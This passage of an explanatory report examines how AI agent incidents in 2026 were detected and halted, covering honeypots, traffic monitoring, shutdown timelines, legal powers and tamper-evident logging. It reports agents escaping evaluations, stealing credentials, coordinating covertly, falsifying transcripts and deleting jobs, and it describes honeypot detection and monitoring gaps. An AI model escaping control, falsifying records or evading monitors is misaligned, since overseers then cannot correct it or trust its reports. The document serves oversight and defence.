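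Telemetry seldom shows which model is behind an agent. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) explains that a victim sees the requests that reach its systems and the commands that run there, but not the agent's conversation with its model. The paper cites a campaign in which investigators at the security company Palo Alto Networks could identify the model as DeepSeek because the attacker had accidentally left session logs exposed. The operator in Pham's case similarly left a server open to view.

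Pasquini and colleagues tried to get around this by building decoy services that make a visitor write something before it receives what it requested. For example, a decoy might require a written record of a planned change before providing credentials. Models differ in wording, organization and the details they include, so a classifier can compare the text with samples from known models. Some decoys also request the model's name when it connects.

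Using both kinds of evidence, the system picked the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time. In 92 percent of runs in a separate experiment, it identified which of four harnesses the agent was using. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the model.

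A victim could use this method only if it had installed the decoys before the attack. The classifier also picks the closest match among models it can already recognize, so it would have misidentified the unreleased model that drove most of the July break-in, unless that model had named itself.

Even a victim that knows which model was used won't know which organization was running it. That could be any of the developer's customers, and the developer would still have to search its own records to find out. But the victim would know whom to call. In July, a clue that pointed to OpenAI could have saved Hugging Face up to a week.

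### What decoy systems have caught

Researchers also put decoys, called honeypots, on the open internet to find out how many attackers use AI agents. Honeypots have no legitimate users, so almost any visit is suspicious. This largely avoids the false alarms that overwhelm monitors of ordinary activity. But it is hard to tell AI agents apart from the simple scripts that scan the internet all day.

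*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) set up deliberately vulnerable servers containing hidden instructions for language models, which an agent may follow but a script ignores. It then used response times to separate agents from people, who take longer to reply. It counted eight possible agents in 8,130,731 attempts.

Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard has data up to December 2025. By then the project's servers had recorded 16,629,593 interactions, with 14 possible agents and three that passed both tests. If the dashboard continues the paper's count, the 8.5 million interactions since the paper added six possible agents, so the rate of possible agents did not rise.

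The flat count doesn't show that AI attacks stayed rare. An agent that ignores the hidden instructions looks like a script in these figures, and Pasquini and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. The test therefore probably detects a smaller share of agents than it used to, so the count could have stayed flat while the number of agents grew.

Newer honeypots have produced better evidence about individual agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses before Symantec, a security company, published its findings on October 21. The number of requests doesn't show how many agents were involved, because one program can send many requests and many senders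 may have been scripts.

In the summer of 2026, the decoy captured the full instructions of an agent designed to take up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval. The agent was looking for AI services it could use for its reasoning at their owners' expense. The instructions show what its makers intended, but the decoy did not run the agent's tools, so the capture is not evidence that any attack succeeded.

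The Japanese technology site @IT gives a smaller count in *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた*. The security company NebuSec opened a set of honeypots to the public on November 15, 2026, and verified five sessions by attack agents. It observed the visits on November 30, two days after publishing a study of the honeypots, so some of the visitors may have been curious readers.

Honeypots work best against attackers that search widely for any weak target. The July agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it held the answers to their test, so a honeypot elsewhere on the internet would not have revealed them, though one inside Hugging Face's network might have. Some agents can also recognize honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite one that correctly identified common honeypots 97 percent of the time when its instructions included a list of clues, and 19 percent without it.

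### What cloud providers can see without reading content

A cloud provider can see who pays for a machine, how long it runs and where it sends data, even if it never looks at the content. This could reveal an agent, because an agent calls its model at every step, and each call crosses the network unless the model runs on the same machine.

A small number of cloud companies run most of the world's leading AI models. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) call this the inference chokepoint (inference means running a trained model). They consider traffic to those companies the most reliable place to detect an AI system that is operating outside human control.

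Suppose a company's payroll server has never contacted an AI provider, and one night it starts sending a request every few seconds. The cloud provider could notice the change without reading any of the requests, but the company may just have installed a new payroll assistant. Elastic offers a rule that detects connections to common AI services, but recommends it for learning what normal traffic looks like, not for identifying attacks on its own. As more businesses use agents, this traffic will become more common and a smaller share of it will be suspicious.

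An unexpectedly high bill may also reveal an attack. Google's researchers, quoted by Help Net Security, describe the cost of advanced models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers. Some attackers avoid this cost by hijacking someone else's service, as the agent in Symantec's decoy tried to do, and the owner pays for the extra use. An owner who checks only the monthly bill could notice up to a month late. A daily spending alert would usually cut that delay to a day, which is still too slow for a six-hour campaign.

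Usage patterns at OpenAI, where the July break-in originated, would probably have revealed little about it. The company was running large numbers of its own agents on its own models, which is normal for an AI developer. A cloud provider would have had to distinguish an escaped evaluation from an authorized one, and both use a lot of computing power.

The companies best placed to see these patterns have little reason to look for them. Bollinger and colleagues point out that cloud providers and sellers of model access are not the organizations now watching for AI safety risks, and recommend formal arrangements for sharing data with independent monitors. Someone would still have to investigate a warning based on traffic patterns, and the customer might object to its provider passing on details of its activity.

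### Searching public sources

*Signals in the Noise*, a paper by a team at the non-profit Arcadia Impact, is mainly about open-source intelligence, which means investigating with publicly available information. The team reviewed research from several fields and interviewed 14 specialists in areas such as AI security, cybersecurity and nuclear non-proliferation. They considered one scenario in which an agent escapes and gathers resources for itself, and another in which an agent with a legitimate job in an institution gradually exceeds its role.

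The paper identifies 12 kinds of trace and rates how feasible each would be to monitor and how useful for detection. The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates of detection or false alarms. The paper came out on June 23, 2026, about two and a half weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the incident offers a rough test of the ratings.

One public trace turned up in July. SC Media's sponsored article *Dead drops in public* (2026) describes how a threat-intelligence service found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had stored tools, stolen files and the output of their commands. The service retrieved 510 of the 544 items it listed. The first upload came at 17:01 on July 11, less than an hour after the agents' first command on a Hugging Face server. The uploads covered eight and a half hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

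The table gives the paper's ratings for six of the traces. The last column is an assessment based on what is now known about July.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Use in the July break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users report an AI system misbehaving | High | High | None, because the agents had no outside users |
| An agent doing far more than its task requires | High | High | Clear only to someone who knew the task |
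| Traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High | Little, because OpenAI ran the models itself |
| Unexpected connections, or copying to new machines | Low; high with regulatory access | High | Strong, but mostly in private records |
| Activity in public code repositories, and exposed keys | High | Medium | Strong, for part of the attack |
| Continuous activity at inhuman speed | Medium | Low | Visible to Hugging Face, but no help in identifying the source |

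The most feasible traces would therefore have missed much of the incident, and one of the most useful was mainly in company records. The public repositories were an exception, but files like these give an early warning only if an analyst reads them, recognizes that they come from an attack in progress and contacts the victim.

Bollinger and colleagues accept that public sources can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, but see them as a way to spot anomalies and build a case for access to private data. They also write that outsiders can monitor the inference chokepoint without privileged access, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that cloud providers and sellers of model access are the ones who can see the relevant traces.

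They also wrote that nobody had confirmed a real loss-of-control incident that they could use to test their methods. By then, Claude had broken into several organizations' systems, and OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission. The developers had records of these events, but the public did not know about them.

The paper favours focusing first on agents that institutions have deployed themselves, because this requires no new AI capabilities and leaves more for outsiders to study. One model for this work is the Loss of Control Observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The observatory collects conversations that users have posted online and has documented hundreds of incidents. This method finds behaviour that users notice and choose to share, so it is better suited to detecting a chatbot that lies to its user than an agent that works unobserved.

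### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents contain even less first-hand information. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor scans reputable news media. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also accept reports from the public.

A database that relies on news reports can't list an incident until someone has discovered it and made it public. For Claude's January break-in, this took more than seven months. Such databases are therefore of little use for halting an incident, although an entry may prompt other developers to search their records for something similar.

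News coverage also favours dramatic events involving well-known companies and identifiable victims. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting AI near misses, such as an escape attempt that a firewall blocked. A blocked attack could count in the AI Incident Database, which includes events that nearly caused harm, but not in the OECD's database, whose definition requires actual harm.

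Anyone using a database to study trends would need the date of each incident as well as its publication date, because the log searches after July 2026 made many older events public at once.

Reports from the public are more useful for harm that is spread thinly over many people. Sidhu and colleagues note that the developer and the business using a system may both be unable to detect such harm, so finding it depends on complaints from those affected. One person's suspicion that a dating profile is fake is weak evidence, but 500 similar complaints about one app could justify an investigation.

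### Staff and outside evaluators

Employees can notice problems that outsiders cannot. OpenAI staff saw the agents' message board in May, and others learned of it in June, but neither warning reached the leaders who could have acted. Some of what the public knows about the company's monitoring also came from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters.

The anonymous staff channel that Illinois will require from 2027 may help warnings reach senior managers, but it is internal, so they won't automatically reach a regulator. It also relies on an employee recognizing that something is wrong, so the on-call staff who dismissed the June 27 alert would have had no reason to use it.

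The main change in outside evaluation since September 2026 is the agreements OpenAI announced in November with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators. The tasks announced for METR and Apollo test how well OpenAI's detection works, but neither involves permanent outside monitoring of the company's alerts.

Such reviews can still uncover incidents. Anthropic, for example, found Claude's January break-in while preparing records for METR. An evaluator inside a company could shorten the delay further by reading alerts as they arrive, if it could also contact senior managers or a regulator without waiting for permission.

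Evaluators who have run attack agents might also know what to look for. Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios that his team saw similar escapes in 2019. His co-founder was running a prototype on his home network when it logged in to a sound card's control page with a default password. It then got out through a badly configured firewall and began scanning systems beyond his network. One person can follow a single agent this way, but not the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched in July.

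### What governments can detect for themselves

Governments can detect incidents in tests they run themselves. UK AISI caught both OpenAI's models and Claude Mythos 5 this way. It could also publish its findings without waiting for a developer to disclose anything. Its August account of the Mythos case, quoted by Alspach (2026) in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, described the agent's fake identities more than two months before Anthropic's review appeared.

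Through its own tests, a government can see incidents only in the models it tests, and only while it is testing them. UK AISI would not have seen the July break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened during OpenAI's own evaluation.

Governments can also watch their own networks, but the record is less encouraging. The research lab Transluce told the Canadian government about the attempted hacks of Library and Archives Canada 111 days after the second attempt. The attempts were crude and did little harm, and government security staff may have taken them for routine failed attacks. The Philadelphia police received Claude's false tip directly, but their website marked it as spam. In both cases the authorities had evidence of the incident, but someone else established that an AI agent was behind it.

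Intelligence agencies may be able to see more. The specialists interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* were most confident in monitoring network traffic to AI providers, which resembles the interception these agencies already do. The agencies rarely publish what they detect, so outsiders can't judge whether they watch for AI incidents or would recognize one.

Governments depend on others to tell them about almost everything else. California's emergency office receives reports from developers, and prosecutors can demand documents once they know whom to investigate, but neither arrangement lets the state monitor a developer's systems in real time. Private companies also hold much of the evidence about criminals and foreign spies who use AI. For example, Google's researchers report that they have not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, but they base this on Google's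 own investigations and services.

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring organization independent of AI developers. It would begin with public sources and work with government AI institutes to get access to private data. They argue that charitable donors could fund it now. The organization could search for public traces more systematically than volunteers do, but it would face the problem Transluce had in Canada, where finding the activity did not establish whose agents were responsible.

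## How quickly systems have been halted, and who can order it

Finding everything that has to be shut down can take much longer than deciding to stop a system. By July 20, 2026, nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. It took another nine days to shut down the last copy it has reported from the family of models that drove the attack.

### OpenAI's shutdown after July 20

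The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. ExploitGym is the hacking evaluation the agents escaped from, and a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one stage of its training.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Days after attribution |
|---|---|---|
| July 19, 17:37 UTC | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs | – |
| July 20 | Blocked all new ExploitGym runs and cut research workloads' outbound network access | 0 |
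| By July 23 | Reported all work with the model family shut down, and locked the weights | 3 |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the main model, and of models derived from it | 5 |
| July 29 | Found and shut down another checkpoint from the family | 9 |

The broadest measures were the fastest. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It could do this without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI then reviewed the paused work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume.

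Stopping one family of models took longer because OpenAI had to find every copy. It is unclear from its report what training and use remained to stop on July 25 if all work with the family had ended by July 23. The later step may have covered derived models, or the earlier reports that work had ended may have been wrong. Those reports were incomplete, because another checkpoint turned up on July 29. OpenAI describes it as "low-traffic", which may explain why staff missed it. There is no sign that it did any harm.

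To stop a model reliably, a developer needs a list of all the model's running copies. For each copy, the list should record the checkpoint, the model it derives from, the machines it runs on and the person who can shut it down. OpenAI's planned tool for stopping evaluations by task or type of agent will miss any run with the wrong label. A few missed agents could matter, since the July message board attracted more than 50 agents within hours of its first message.

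Anything agents create also remains after their run ends. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They had to do this because the agents that attacked OpenAI on July 19 had used keys that earlier agents left behind.

In two other halts that month, Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations and UK AISI contained OpenAI's models within about an hour of an alert. These halts were simpler because neither organization first had to trace every copy of a model through a large company.

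### The pauses in August and September

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned training runs were still on hold, but that smaller runs and evaluations continued.

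The September pause followed a new escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on September 20. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training and internal use on October 1, 11 days after the pause began.

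By those dates, the pause began on the day of the incident, which suggests a much faster response than in July. The halt could still have taken anywhere from minutes to most of a day.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting. This is a reason for pausing longer after an escape than the two days OpenAI allowed in early July.

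OpenAI says its tests found no internet route that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", which doesn't rule out one that is harder to exploit. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the repairs. On October 23, 22 days after training resumed, OpenAI announced the restart.

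### The 30-minute rule

Since July, OpenAI has had a time limit for deciding whether to pause worrying AI activity. Its chain-of-thought monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting such activity. The most serious alerts, such as one about an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The two periods add up to an hour, not counting the time before the monitor detects the activity or the time engineers need to stop it.

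If the rule had applied to the July 19 alert, which came at 12:03, staff would have had until 12:33 to rule out an incident. In fact, they began stopping the evaluation more than five hours after 12:33. A pause under the rule would probably have prevented the agents from reading 956 passwords and keys at 14:43. However, the alert came from a general cybersecurity tool, and OpenAI announced the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, so the rule may not cover such alerts.

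The rule might not have changed the June 27 decision, because on-call staff could have dismissed the port-sweep alert within the half hour as normal for a hacking evaluation. It helps only if staff must identify which test the agents came from and confirm that the agents stayed within their authorization.

OpenAI is also working on a system that would end evaluations automatically if staff don't respond to a page within "a short period of time". It would not have helped on June 27, when staff did respond, or at Hugging Face, where no page was sent. It also depends on a working monitor, and the credentials that agents stole on July 19 included some for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

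### The US order against two Claude models

The clearest example of a government halt came a month before the July break-in. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to both models.

The order was formally a Commerce Department letter, though it is often described as a White House directive. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users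 because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Both models were off worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

The halt had to extend beyond Anthropic's own service. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic asked AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised business customers to look for internal tools that still called the models and vendors that might keep sending them requests. A complete developer inventory therefore includes distributors.

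The order came after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. No known attack triggered the order. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, a conclusion it had an obvious interest in reaching.

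The government says it did its own analysis. S&P Global quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, as saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. According to Just Security, the government did not publish the order or its reasons. So outsiders can't tell how much evidence it had beyond Amazon's report.

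On June 26, the government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a company privately that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses in using the letter this way. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, but the order applied to all foreign nationals. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

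The main legal question is whether someone who uses a hosted model receives an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if there is an actual release. A Claude user receives answers, not the model's weights or source code, and the department has said before that potential access to technology is not a release.

The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude software in machine-readable form, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation may not be enough to bring access to a model under those rules. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein considered the government's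 authority plausible. The Harvard essay calls that authority "novel and uncertain" and notes that opponents sued on June 23.

Even if the order was lawful, a similar order would be a poor way to stop an incident like July's. The order restricted who could access the models, so staff who were US citizens could have kept running an internal evaluation. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Limits on customers did not prevent GPT-5.6 Sol from taking part in the July break-in, because OpenAI was running it internally.

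### What other authorities can order

The European Commission has a more explicit power over general-purpose models. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply from August 2, 2026.

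Before making such a request, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider may offer binding commitments. A panel of independent experts can also alert the Commission to a risk. This procedure gives the provider more chance to correct a mistake than Anthropic had in June. It is better suited to a dangerous model already on sale than to an attack that takes 13 hours. It probably does not cover internal evaluations, because the Act exempts research and testing.

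US states must rely mainly on the courts to halt an AI system. The reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports and allow fines, but they don't set up an emergency office that can switch off a model. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed 18 weeks after the July break-in ended, seeks an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A court can issue a temporary order much faster, but the state must first know about the danger and have evidence to show a judge.

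A future federal law could limit what states can do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) states that the federal government generally can't override state AI laws without an act of Congress, despite a December 2025 executive order.

China includes AI incidents in its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The country's emergency law divides emergency work into four phases: preparing, watching for early signs, responding and rebuilding. A national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025.

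The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. They say providers should act quickly after identifying an emergency, but they are guidance, not a government order to stop a particular model. Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophic AI risks underdeveloped because existing measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems.

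The table shows what each authority would need to know before it could justify a halt.

| Authority | Information it needs | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Whether a model on the EU market poses a serious risk or its provider is breaking the rules | Provider's reports and documents, the Commission's own evaluations, the expert panel |
| US Commerce Department | Whether foreign access to a particular model endangers national security | CAISI's tests, other companies, intelligence agencies |
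| US state courts | What the developer did, and why it is unlawful or dangerous | The state attorney general, using company reports, subpoenaed records and witnesses |
| Chinese authorities | What kind of incident is happening and how severe it is | Mainly the provider's own monitoring |

In an incident like July's, most of this information would have to come from the developer, which could stop the run itself once it understood what was happening. Government powers matter more if the developer refuses to act or if several companies offer the same dangerous model.

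Few countries have prepared for either situation. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 31, 2026. Fewer than 30 percent, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and fewer than 30 percent had a relatively stable capacity to control how AI systems are deployed. The assessment counts publicly documented arrangements, so it doesn't measure how quickly a government would act.

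### Wrong halts and late halts

A halt costs something whether or not the incident turns out to be real. If p is the probability that an alert is real, H is the harm that stopping now would prevent and C is the cost of stopping, then a halt is worthwhile on average when:

pH > C

Suppose that pausing one evaluation for an hour costs $1,000 and could prevent a $10 million break-in. The pause is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real. If withdrawing a model from all customers to prevent the same break-in costs $5 million, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer should be more willing to pause a test than to shut down a public service.

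False alarms could still make the 30-minute rule expensive. In the earlier example, the imaginary developer's better two-stage monitor produced about 20 false alerts a day. If each one paged staff, and they could rule out 90 percent within half an hour, the rule would cause about two unnecessary pauses a day. Those pauses would be a nuisance for small tests but a serious expense for a large training run. OpenAI says its new security requirements have already brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

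The June order shows how a halt can also weaken defences. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among cybersecurity and technology companies, while such models were changing how companies find and fix software flaws. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the order took a useful tool from defenders without denying much to attackers. The order may have been justified if the government knew of a more serious danger, but the government has not published the evidence.

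Mistaken halts may also discourage people from sharing what they find. Amazon's research led to an 18-day shutdown of another company's product. Developers who expect their own reports to lead to similar shutdowns have another reason to avoid looking for problems or to describe the ones they find as minor.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a technique on how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. A shared scale could help a government decide when to act, but an independent body would need to do the scoring, because a developer has an interest in a low score for its own model.

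Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend that developers and governments set thresholds in advance and keep several responses available, including human takeover, reduced functions, a return to an earlier version and full shutdown. A short pause on weak evidence, followed by a longer one if investigators find more, would limit the harm from both late halts and unnecessary ones.

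### What nobody can recall

The June order worked within hours because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled the machines running the models. A developer has no such control over an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. When OpenAI postponed an open model in July 2025 for more safety checks, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said one reason was that the company could not take the model back after release.

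A government could order a developer to remove the official download, and cloud companies could refuse to run the model. These steps would make new copies harder to get, but existing copies on private machines would keep working. In practice, the European Commission's power to order a recall would only stop further distribution of such a model. US export controls may not apply, because the regulations exempt software already widely disseminated.

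Stolen weights present the same problem, and nobody may know who has them. After the July break-in, OpenAI moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These steps protect the copies OpenAI still holds, but would not affect a usable copy already stolen.

Distillation can spread a model's abilities even if its weights never leave the developer. Shutting down the original stops anyone from collecting more answers, but models already trained on its answers keep working.

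An agent's effects can also continue after it is stopped. Stopping Claude Mythos 5, for example, would not have removed its malicious package from the 15 systems that had already installed it. Passwords that an agent has posted online remain usable until their owners change them, so the developer still has to tell those owners after stopping every copy of the model.

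## What monitoring would be needed, and what it would cost

The reporting laws largely let developers decide how closely to watch their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own plans since July, and researchers had already proposed parts of a common standard. But in two of the most detailed proposals, Sidhu and colleagues exclude monitoring before release, and Ortega's incident regime covers only public deployments. The best-documented break-ins by AI agents in 2026 began in tests, so a full specification must also cover the developer's own training, testing and internal use.

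### Covering every place a model runs

A monitor should check every session in which a model can use tools, whether during training, during evaluation, or in use by employees, contractors or customers. In July, OpenAI's evaluations lacked chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI wrote in its August report that it had extended this monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its most advanced models, and to internal use of coding agents. It still aimed to cover "all workloads where the model is connected to tools".

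*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, lists the sampling rates Anthropic has published for its internal monitoring. One monitor reads everything that models write in extended-thinking mode in common agent software. Another also reads the instructions the model received. It checks 25 percent of high-impact actions by common coding agents, 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which models use tools, and about 0.02 percent of everything else. By the earlier sampling formula, a monitor with a recall of 0.9 has an even chance of catching an incident after about three high-impact actions, or after about 385 exchanges in the 0.2 percent category.

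These rates predate Anthropic's main repairs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the risk report came out on August 14 and covers the period up to July 15. On August 31, Anthropic said it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, but it gave no new rates.

The commentary also describes an incident that the monitoring did not cover, because Anthropic did not log the AI use of the employee involved. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff found out. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

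Missing coverage can also look like an absence of misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers for traffic from the contractors who give feedback on its models. This traffic included roughly 133 million exchanges from about 50,000 people. The setting also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. A later search of stored transcripts flagged 62 that did not come from authorized attack tests, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them.

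A developer could catch this kind of failure by testing every route daily with a harmless request that should trigger the monitor. If no alert arrives, the monitor isn't working on that route. A daily test could have exposed the contractor gap within a day instead of 11 months. The test covers only routes the developer knows about, so an auditor should also compare the number of tokens the monitors read with the number the company's servers processed. A large difference would reveal unmonitored use, even through routes nobody had listed.

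### Records that agents can't change

Investigators need separate records to check transcripts against, because the agents in July falsified parts of some transcripts. The developer should therefore keep network, host and identity records on machines that the agents don't control. OpenAI is setting up a common baseline for monitoring identity systems, networks and the services that manage its clusters. It is also adding sensors to individual machines to detect events such as a program gaining extra privileges.

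Network records can be easier to interpret than transcripts. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments in which Claude attacked real companies, and who was responsible for reviewing them. He wrote that the company had not answered his earlier question about unusual activity in those environments. The environments were supposed to have no internet access, so any connection to an outside company would have been a clear warning, which a simple rule could have detected without judging what Claude intended.

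Identity records show who is using which system. In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for Anthropic's models. They could access Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. An alert when someone uses a key to call a model the key's owner has no reason to use might have shortened that period.

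Sidhu and colleagues recommend logging each session's inputs, outputs, model version and settings, and keeping a dated record of changes to the model, its safeguards and its access to tools. The July investigation suggests also logging the time of every action, the agent that started each sub-agent, and the limits of the authorized task. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors these limits, because a monitor can't otherwise distinguish an authorized attack from an escape.

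The same guidelines call for logs that reveal unauthorized changes. One common method is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Each log entry gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

fingerprint of entry i = H(fingerprint of entry i − 1, text of entry i)

If an intruder edits an old entry, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. The intruder could recalculate them all, so the developer should deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside organization every hour. Each deposited copy would expose any later change to entries recorded before it was deposited.

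A hash chain can't detect entries that were false when the system wrote them or events that never reached the log. A record of each action should therefore go straight to separate storage that accepts new entries but no edits. This would also have preserved some of the activity missing from July's transcripts after the agents' working environments reset.

Developers need to keep logs long enough for late discoveries. The earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July went undetected for roughly three months, according to Casar, so a developer should keep test transcripts for much longer than that, perhaps a year. Anthropic is moving towards keeping customer logs for 30 days on its most capable models. That is long enough to connect the steps of a short campaign, but too short to search for misuse discovered three months later. Of the seven incidents with public dates in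 the earlier table, only the Hugging Face break-in certainly came to light within 30 days. Keeping flagged conversations longer than the rest could reduce this problem.

### Linking sessions and identifying agents

A developer should be able to group sessions by account, access key, task and the agent that started them. Otherwise it may miss an operation that a user has split into harmless-looking requests. According to the commentary, Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen keys or accounts against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests over time.

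Linking also matters inside the developer's own systems. OpenAI is drawing up severity levels for alerts, and its planned triggers include unauthorized coordination between agents or between test runs. One agent leaving a note in a software store may look harmless, but it is much stronger evidence of coordination when dozens of agents from separate tests read and answer such notes, as happened in July.

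This kind of linking is harder when agents share an identity. The shared Artifactory login, for example, could not show which agent had written a message. OpenAI removed the login from new research work after the July 5 discovery. A developer could go further by giving each run its own temporary login, tied to the model version, the test and the employee responsible.

Outsiders need a different kind of label, an agent identifier that accompanies an agent's requests. A website could use it to see which organization runs the agent and whom to contact. A digital signature could make the identifier hard to forge, but an escaped agent could still leave it out. July's agents also sent requests through other companies' services, which might not have passed an identifier on. Identifiers would probably work better for agents that stray from their tasks while using authorized internet access, such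 as those on the German wiki.

Few developers have published plans for tracing what their models do outside their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues examined the safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that only those of Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly covered attribution after release. NVIDIA's method is to watermark a model's output, which helps trace text or images but not necessarily an agent's login to a server. The survey covered public documents, so other developers may do more in private.

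Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank possible security projects. The specialists ranked detailed permissions for agents, with a way to audit what the agents do in outside systems, third in importance.

### From an alert to a decision

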